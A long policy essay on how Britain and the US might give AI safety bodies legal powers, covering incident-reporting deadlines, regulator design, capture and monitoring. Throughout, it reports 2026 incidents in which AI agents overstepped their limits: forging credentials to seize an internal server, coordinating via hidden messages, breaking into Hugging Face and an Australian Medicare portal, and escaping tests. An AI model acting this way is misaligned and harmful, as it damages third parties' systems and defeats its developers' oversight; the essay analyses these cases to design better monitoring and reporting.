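In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed "major concern" that the institute, which relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, could not get access to their future models, Research Professional News reported. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, has argued since 2024 that legal powers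 are needed to back the institute's tests.

Ministers preferred to rely on the regulators Britain already had. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This makes sense for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, which a health regulator understands, but it doesn't help with a model that a developer uses only in its own research, because no hospital, bank or other customer uses it.

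The first committee to call for a regulator was the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) covers AI as a whole, from facial recognition to software that flags workers for discipline. The committee wants an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that could set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The committee also wants Parliament to put AISI on a statutory basis.

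Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one central body may not know enough about how different industries use AI. That is a good objection to making one body responsible for both medical tools and legal software. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because how a developer trained a model does not depend on which industry uses it.

In October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four developers, then AISI and government officials. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI but identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

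The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law sets out the main proposals:

| Subject | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|
| Model access | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| Verification | Developers must substantiate their safety claims, and the regulator can require an independent check |
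| Changes to a system | A material change in capabilities, safeguards or use triggers a new assessment |
| Incidents | Reporting becomes compulsory, and whistleblowers get protected channels |
| Regulator | A body separate from AISI can pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services |

Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The safeguards would apply during development as well as after release, so they could cover internal use.

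### What the government has accepted

On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. The changes would help organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also pointed out that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. A hospital could report that an AI agent had broken into its network, but it would need the developer's logs to explain why the agent did it.

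Burnham's statement on 30 November went further in its aims. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, which are two of the Commons committee's main demands. But he hopes to achieve them through an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester, due on 27 and 28 November 2027 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Until then he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

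The government has also replied to the human rights committee, after missing its 14 November deadline. It did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory AISI, and said it would keep the current framework under review (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026)). Governments normally have two months to answer a Commons committee, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

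Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has introduced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and monitor the resources that could help build it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the bill. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support.

### Three ways to divide the work

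Parliament could let AISI itself demand documents, answers and models. It could follow the Commons committee and give the powers to a regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser. Or AISI could decide what it needed and ask a regulator or minister to issue a notice demanding it.

British law already has something like the last arrangement. Ofcom can demand information from online services to help a coroner who is investigating a child's death. This lets the coroner, who knows what the inquest needs, rely on Ofcom's knowledge of how to get it from a technology company. The EU's scientific panel has a similar arrangement with the Commission.

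| | AISI holds the powers | A regulator holds them and AISI advises | A regulator or minister issues notices for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust with developers | At risk, especially if AISI can also punish | AISI can remain a research partner | Partly protected, though developers will guess who asked |
| Independence from ministers | Weak while AISI is part of a department | Strong if the law protects its leaders and budget | Strong with a regulator, weak with a minister |
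| Speed | Fastest | Slow until the regulator is running | One extra step |
| Recruitment | Testers stay in one place | Two bodies compete for the same experts | The issuing body mostly needs lawyers |
| Accountability | AISI judges evidence it chose to collect | One body advises and another decides | Unclear unless refusals come with reasons |
| Conflict of interest | AISI may avoid demands that cost it goodwill | The regulator needs fewer favours from developers | A minister may want the company's investment |

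Ministers already face a conflict between seeking investment and overseeing safety. On the day in February 2025 when the government renamed AISI, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Ministers can properly want both, but one who had just announced a partnership would find it awkward to send the partner a legal demand. It would have been even more awkward in September 2026, when the White House reportedly wanted the British kept away from new models.

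The same announcement shows how easily ministers can redirect AISI. They needed no vote in Parliament to say that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A statute could fix AISI's purposes and protect its director from dismissal without good reason. AISI could then resist ministers better, even if it stayed inside a department.

A separate regulator would be more independent but would take time to build. Ofcom already existed when Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act* in October 2023, and had spent years preparing. Even so, services did not have to comply with the first main safety duties until March 2025, about 17 months later. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete would double more than three times in that period.

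Parliament could avoid some of this delay by letting Ofcom issue notices for AISI until the new regulator was ready. Ofcom's staff already draft such notices and have defended them in the High Court. They know little about frontier models, but AISI could write the questions. The law could require Ofcom to send a notice within two working days of a request, or to explain in writing why it refused. Without such a deadline, Ofcom might not send an urgent question about a new model until the model was already on sale.

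### How accident investigators get people to talk

The strongest argument against giving AISI powers is that developers' engineers would stop talking to it openly. Accident investigators have had the same worry for decades. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport but separate from the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines. Its inspectors try to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

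The inspectors still have strong legal powers to examine wreckage, take records and require witnesses to answer questions. But they can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, and the law protects what witnesses tell them.

A High Court case tested that protection after a jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham Airshow in August 2015, killing 11 people. Sussex Police asked for the investigators' material. In 2016 the court let the police have film from cameras in the aircraft, but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. The court feared that people would be less willing to speak in future investigations if the police could read what they said. The film existed whether or not anyone cooperated, so releasing it did much less to discourage witnesses.

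An AI law could make a similar distinction. AISI could demand logs and interview engineers after an incident, and warn the regulator about any serious danger it found. The regulator could use its own notice to obtain the same logs, but not the interview statements. Narayan's promise that officials will be able to properly review serious AI incidents gives the government a chance to set up such a system.

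The comparison also shows that a body can have information powers without being a regulator, so AISI could have a right to answers and leave fines and bans to another body. The case against letting AISI issue fines is therefore stronger than the case against letting it issue information notices. Some developers would still be less open with AISI if it could compel them to answer, but it is hard to say how much less, because nobody has yet tried this with AI.

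Investigators have weaknesses that an AI institute would need to avoid. They mostly start work after something has gone wrong, and a full investigation often takes a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. They also can't make anyone follow their advice. Aviation rules partly address this by requiring a regulator or company to tell investigators within 90 days what it is doing about a safety recommendation. The deadline for a developer or regulator to respond to a warning from AISI would need to be much shorter.

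### Could either body use the information?

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the human rights committee in February 2026 that lack of money was the greatest obstacle to regulating AI. Her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The commission is one of at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI.

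AISI is much better funded. In 2025 it said its funding was £66 million a year. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Downing Street's announcement doesn't give AISI's share, and defending every school and council could easily use up most of the money.

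The figures abroad are smaller or harder to compare. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote AI research and adoption rather than supervise developers. So although the EU has the broadest legal powers over frontier models, Britain has probably spent more on people who can test them. A British law that created a regulator by taking staff from AISI would lose some of that advantage.

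Pay makes recruitment hard for any public body in this field. AISI advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading researchers can earn at a frontier developer. Some people will accept less money to work on public safety, particularly if they get early access to new models. A regulator that mostly read compliance reports would have less to offer them, but it could borrow testers from AISI for particular cases and recruit its own lawyers and investigators.

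Officials also need computing power. AISI can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 specialised AI chips, while the largest developers have hundreds of thousands. This difference matters less for testing, which takes far less computing power than training. But long tests of AI agents are expensive, and a public body that accepted free credits from a developer, as METR did from OpenAI, would depend on the company it was investigating.

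Developers could fund the regulator through a compulsory levy, as financial firms fund the FCA. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with annual revenue of £20 billion would raise £20 million, more than the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget. Parliament would need to set the rate in law, because if the regulator had to negotiate its budget with the companies each year, they could punish it for being strict.

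### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, when officials spend most of their time with company staff, depend on them for explanations and hope to work with them later. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) was an early warning about this in AI. The committee called the risk "real and growing", according to the Society for Computers & Law.

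An institute without powers is more exposed to some of these pressures, because a developer can respond to an embarrassing report by withholding its next model from the institute. A legal right of access would remove that threat, but officials could still have personal ties to developers.

Officials could declare their financial interests, stay out of cases involving recent employers, and wait before joining a company they had assessed. The wait should apply only to those companies and last perhaps six months, so that it doesn't put off good recruits. The authority could also publish draft standards and pay outside researchers to criticise them. Protected channels for whistleblowers would let former staff tell Parliament about problems that officials had overlooked or played down. The Commons committee heard that contracts and financial pressure discourage staff from raising concerns.

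Companies can also shape the rules in their own favour. OpenAI now supports compulsory safety requirements for frontier developers. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can afford expensive independent tests more easily than their rivals. It is fair to suspect that OpenAI supports the requirements for this reason, but it also wants the rules to focus on the biggest companies, which would spare most small ones. A greater danger is that developers will persuade officials to adopt tests that the developers already know their models can pass.

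### Too many reports

Compulsory reporting can lead firms to report too much, as Britain's system for reporting suspected money laundering shows. Banks and other firms send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports a year. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found in 2019 that many reports were of poor quality. Staff report defensively because they can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion but face little risk for reporting too much.

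There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but their reports would take longer to understand. Suppose five developers each sent two near-miss reports a week, and an analyst needed three days for each:

5 × 2 × 3 = 30 analyst days a week, or six full-time analysts

Six analysts are affordable if the number of reports stays steady, but that number may rise. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). Greater awareness may explain some of the rise, but staff have to read the reports either way.

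A standard form would help officials sort reports by severity and compare developers. Companies could list minor events in a monthly table and send full accounts of only the serious ones. Officials could also use AI to search logs, preferably an open-weight model on government computers, so that no developer's product would process its rivals' secrets. They would have to check a random sample of the logs themselves, since the model might miss the behaviour they were looking for.

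Officials can read a report and still fail to act on it, as happened for too long at Silicon Valley Bank. Dividing the work between AISI and a regulator makes this more likely, because each may assume the other is dealing with the problem. The law should therefore name one official who must decide what to do about each serious report, and require AISI to tell that official when it disagrees with the decision.

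## What should a law contain, and would it have caught the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing, without their developers intending it. The dates show how long it was before governments heard about the incidents, and how much sooner they might have heard if today's reporting laws had applied.

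| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after related alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 20 or 21 July (European Commission) |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September (Australia) |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July (European Commission) |
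| Google's test | May | By September | By September |

The dates given for when Anthropic and Google knew of their incidents are the latest possible ones, because each company knew by the time it went public and may have known much earlier. The month of Google's incident comes from bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian local news report. It calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, which can't be right if Anthropic's incidents began in April.

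The record is much fuller for Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server in May. By 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed signs of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking ability but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

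The agents were back on the internet the next day, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, after another alert. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI told the European Commission before the news came out, which would have been on 20 or 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and the dates support this.

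The Medicare case took longer. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

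The Australian government then added further delay. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated its impact as low. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, after someone in a minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute.

### The deadlines applied to two incidents

The table assumes that the deadlines in New York's law, the EU's code of practice and California's law all applied to both of OpenAI's incidents. It counts from the day OpenAI is known to have connected its models with each incident. For Hugging Face, it also counts from 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over its own server.

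| Deadline | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Hugging Face, from 5 July | Medicare, from 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | 23 July | 8 July | 15 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 25 July | 10 July | 17 August |
| California: 15 days | 4 August | 20 July | 27 August |
| When OpenAI told a government | 20 or 21 July | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |

These are hypotheticals, because New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027 and the EU's code is voluntary. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing, though this matters less for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was already selling it.

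California's law was in force but probably covered neither incident. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or $1 billion of damage, so the only part of the law that might apply is its entry on models that deceive their developer. Agents forged credentials to gain control of OpenAI's server, which might count as deception. But the behaviour would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test was designed to provoke it. The agent in the Medicare case got round an Australian agency's controls rather than OpenAI's, so the entry probably doesn't cover that incident.

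For Medicare, even a strict deadline would have helped only partly. Australia waited 84 days for the email, and OpenAI was apparently unaware of the break-in for about the first 55. Under New York's rule the wait would have been:

55 days until discovery + 3 days to report = 58 days

Even a duty to report immediately would have left Australia waiting 55 days, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until the developer knows about the incident. Such a deadline also gives a slight advantage to a company that doesn't look for incidents. A law should therefore also require developers to log what their agents do with software tools, monitor those logs, and keep someone on duty who can stop a run.

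OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its new targets are still a useful model for a statute. Under these targets, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

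A law could also count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident, so that a company could not gain time by failing to look for incidents. This would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would have to prove what competent monitoring would have caught.

The reports would also have gone to New York, Brussels or California, when the Australian government needed to know. A developer should have to tell its own regulator, the organisation whose systems its model entered, and that organisation's government. Each government would need a contact point staffed at all hours, so that nobody has to use a public inbox.

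If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its own server by New York's deadline, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials might still not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI had already made repairs and its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. But OpenAI would have had to explain the events to an outsider, who could have asked why the tests had resumed.

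### Who the law covers, and what officials may ask

Developers and legislators have published several plans since June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to progress in safety. OpenAI has also called for compulsory national rules, focused on the biggest companies.

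A law could select companies by revenue. A draft bill that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would cover developers that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue of at least $500 million (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In July they introduced the Frontier Act, under which audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Commons business committee would have officials designate high-risk systems instead.

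A revenue threshold is easy to apply but misses a well-funded developer with few customers. Designation can cover such a company, but it would take longer and probably lead to lawsuits. The best compromise is to use computing power to decide who must report incidents and answer questions, and revenue to decide who must pay for audits. A covered developer's duties should extend to all its advanced models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law limited to products on sale would not have covered it.

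Legislators must also decide whether officials can ask questions only to check compliance, as the EU's requests for information mostly do, or also to investigate risk in general, as Ofcom can. When the agents first built their message board in May, they used credentials that OpenAI had given them and exploited no weakness in the server. An official who had heard about it would have struggled to name a rule anyone had broken, but would have had good reason to ask what the agents were telling each other. Under a wider power, companies would have to answer questions that may lead nowhere. The law can limit this burden by requiring officials to give written reasons and keep their demands proportionate.

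### Standing reports and incident reports

Amodei would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, not just before releasing it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that developers disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says regular reports on a company's overall risk would add to what California and New York already require.

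A company that wants to tell officials as little as possible could fill compulsory risk reports with generalities. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring these reports but can't see how to write a requirement that developers couldn't game. He says Anthropic already keeps two safety frameworks, one written for California's law and the other for its own use.

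Each report should therefore include facts that officials can check. A developer could list every test it ran with safeguards switched off, every alert about an agent's behaviour, and what staff decided to do about each alert. A monthly list for June would have included the alert of the 27th and the decision to let the test continue. This would probably add little paperwork, since developers need most of these records anyway.

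A law could define a reportable incident by the harm it causes or by a list of events. Harm-based definitions like those in the EU and California produce fewer reports but leave out most near misses, though Japan's draft would cover some. A list of events would have caught the takeover of OpenAI's server. OpenAI has begun writing a similar list for its own staff, and its planned triggers for raising an alarm include attempts by a model to get round its restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security. A regulator could start from those three and require a report even if nobody was harmed. This would produce more reports, including some about harmless events.

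The law should require a short first notice, followed by a full account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited to tell Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-stage rule would have removed that reason for waiting.

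In September OpenAI reportedly promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. In some cases this is quicker than California's 15-day deadline. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and it can change the promise at any time.

### Notices, records and outside checks

OpenAI asked METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the request covered only events between 7 and 13 July. The first messages in May, the alert of 27 June and the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July fell outside that period. The two groups wrote 91 pages on that week, but a regulator would also have wanted to know why nobody had stopped the tests earlier.

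Officials could use an information notice to demand those earlier records. They should be able to send one to anyone with relevant information, as Ofcom can, not just to the developer. After this attack, officials could have compared OpenAI's account with those of Hugging Face and JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Answering notices takes engineers away from the emergency, so the first notice should contain only a few factual questions and an order to keep records.

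Australia found out about the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI still had logs to search. The company documented the break-in about 55 days after it happened, so a developer that deleted logs after 30 days might never have known. The law should let officials order a company to preserve logs after an incident. It should also set a minimum period for keeping agents' logs, perhaps a year, because an order can't bring back logs that have already been deleted. Keeping logs longer requires more storage and creates some risk for any customers whose data appears in them.

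Legislators have paid more attention to tracking agents than to keeping records of them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives announced in September, would ask NIST for guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents and monitor their actions. Guidelines would be cheaper for companies than a legal duty, but the least careful developers could ignore them.

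Under the Frontier Act, licensed organisations would check developers' practices. Amodei also wants evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic already works with some. Such evaluators could have noticed the message board while it was growing, whereas an annual auditor would have learned of it afterwards. But thezvi reports that developers haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A statute would have to specify which systems evaluators can see and whom they should tell about a danger.

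Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the plan would give oversight to organisations with close ties to Anthropic. It assumes the worst of everyone involved, but such ties are a real problem. The regulator should therefore approve the evaluators and decide what they examine, even if developers pay them, as the FCA does with skilled-person reports.

The checks should include security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of both, because OpenAI's model behaved in ways the company hadn't intended and the company's test environment failed to contain it.

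### Testing and the power to stop

Amodei prefers compulsory testing that could lead the government to block a model over testing that only measures it. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, or its training and internal use. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers of advanced systems maintain ways to shut them down.

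Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete would grow by about a third to a half in that time, which puts a developer at a real disadvantage if its rivals don't have to wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which suggests that even a supporter of the rule finds the longer period hard to adopt alone. Others think the plan is too weak, including Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

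A test just before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing a model that it didn't plan to release. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, which is also what safety institutes ask for. A law that requires more testing of this kind will create more opportunities for the same accident, so it should set containment standards for anyone who runs the tests, including the government.

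Information powers would be useful even without a power to block models. Congress could pass the reporting duties first if it can't agree on when to stop a company, since officials need the reports to make that decision well. But until Congress added a power to block models, a government that learned of an imminent disaster would have to rely on persuasion or emergency laws.

### Penalties, confidentiality and expiry

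The Frontier Act would allow civil or criminal penalties. Fines based on turnover, as in the EU, would deter a large developer better than the fixed maximums in the state laws. A law could also add a daily penalty for refusing to answer. The regulator should use these penalties for late, false or missing reports. A developer that reports an accident promptly should not pay a fine just because the accident happened.

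A company that reports an incident could still have to compensate the victims. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. But lawyers would then search every incident report for admissions. A statute could forbid them from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available to the courts. Victims would have to do more work to prove their case, but that seems acceptable in exchange for earlier warnings.

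Amodei would make companies disclose serious incidents publicly and share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators. Governments may also want secrecy. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual consent. His agency had already taken the portal offline, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect the portal itself. The government announced the incident six days later. A law could allow secrecy until someone fixes the weakness and then require a public summary within, say, 30 days. Officials would have to spend time removing details that could help other attackers.

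Legislators often add an expiry date to get a contested law passed. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws on AI model development, but only for three years. By the time the states regained their powers, developers would probably have replaced their leading models several times. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Companies would face less uniform rules, but this would prevent a weak federal law from replacing stronger state ones.

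Information powers shouldn't expire automatically, as those in the Defense Production Act do, because a government could lose them in the middle of an investigation. Officials should review the thresholds and the list of reportable events every year, because these details will become outdated much faster than the powers themselves. The legislature could review the whole law every three years. Regular changes will make companies somewhat less certain about what they have to report.

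Pending American bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders support legislation but may face a cool response from the White House.

### The burden on smaller firms

Trump wrote in September that the rules AI executives were asking for could drive their own companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Hot Air suspects that Anthropic wants rules that would give it an advantage over competitors. That suspicion deserves more attention than Trump's warning, because a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. An outside review at the FCA's average cost of £2.5 million would take less than 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but a quarter for a company with revenue of £10 million.

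This is a good reason to exempt smaller developers from annual audits and embedded evaluators, but not from reporting serious incidents. A company that can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations can send a short notice within 72 hours. The law would not cover start-ups that build products on someone else's model unless they also trained a frontier model themselves.

Smaller developers would still have to log and monitor their agents, which could be expensive. A regulator could help by publishing free monitoring tools and accepting simple reports. But it shouldn't exempt small companies from the duty, because their agents could break into a hospital's computer systems too.

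### Too many reports to read

OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so even a rare event could produce a flood of reports. Suppose that one run in a million met the definition of an incident, and an analyst needed three days for each report:

1 billion runs ÷ 1 million = 1,000 reports

1,000 × 3 days = 3,000 analyst days, or about 14 analysts working for a year

That would be for one developer, so the law should require one report for each connected series of events, however many runs or agents took part. The Hugging Face attack would have produced one report with updates, not hundreds. Less serious events could go into the monthly list, where officials would look for patterns.

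Grouping won't solve the whole problem. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and still let the test continue, and Australian officials rated the Medicare break-in as low impact. The officials had no evidence of harm to patients, so their rating was reasonable for that portal. But it described the damage done, and a safety institute would have been more interested in an agent that kept looking for a way in after the system had refused it. Reports should go to someone who looks for dangerous behaviour as well as someone who repairs the damage.

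### Candour inside companies

A legal duty could make companies more guarded. OpenAI admits in its technical report that staff let the June test continue, and a company that expected a fine for that decision might have described it more vaguely. thezvi finds embarrassing and alarming material in the voluntary risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google, and under a legal duty companies could start writing these reports mainly to satisfy lawyers. If Anthropic does keep a separate framework for California's law, this may already be happening.

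But companies are not always candid when disclosure is voluntary. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, but that doesn't fully answer a claim about executives. The employees' account remains unconfirmed, but OpenAI was slow to confirm the attack whether or not their account is true.

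The law can reduce the damage by treating facts and opinions differently. Companies would have to supply logs, dates and decisions, and would face heavy penalties for concealing them. Engineers' opinions about what went wrong could not be used in enforcement, and staff could take their concerns directly to the safety institute. Legal privilege could have been an obstacle after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked to assist its lawyers. That is another reason to require a separate factual record.

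Developers would probably still be somewhat less candid, and nobody can say by how much until a country tries it. This would matter most in the informal conversations that help testers understand a model, and less for incidents like the Medicare break-in. OpenAI told Australia nothing about that break-in for four weeks after its own security team had documented it.
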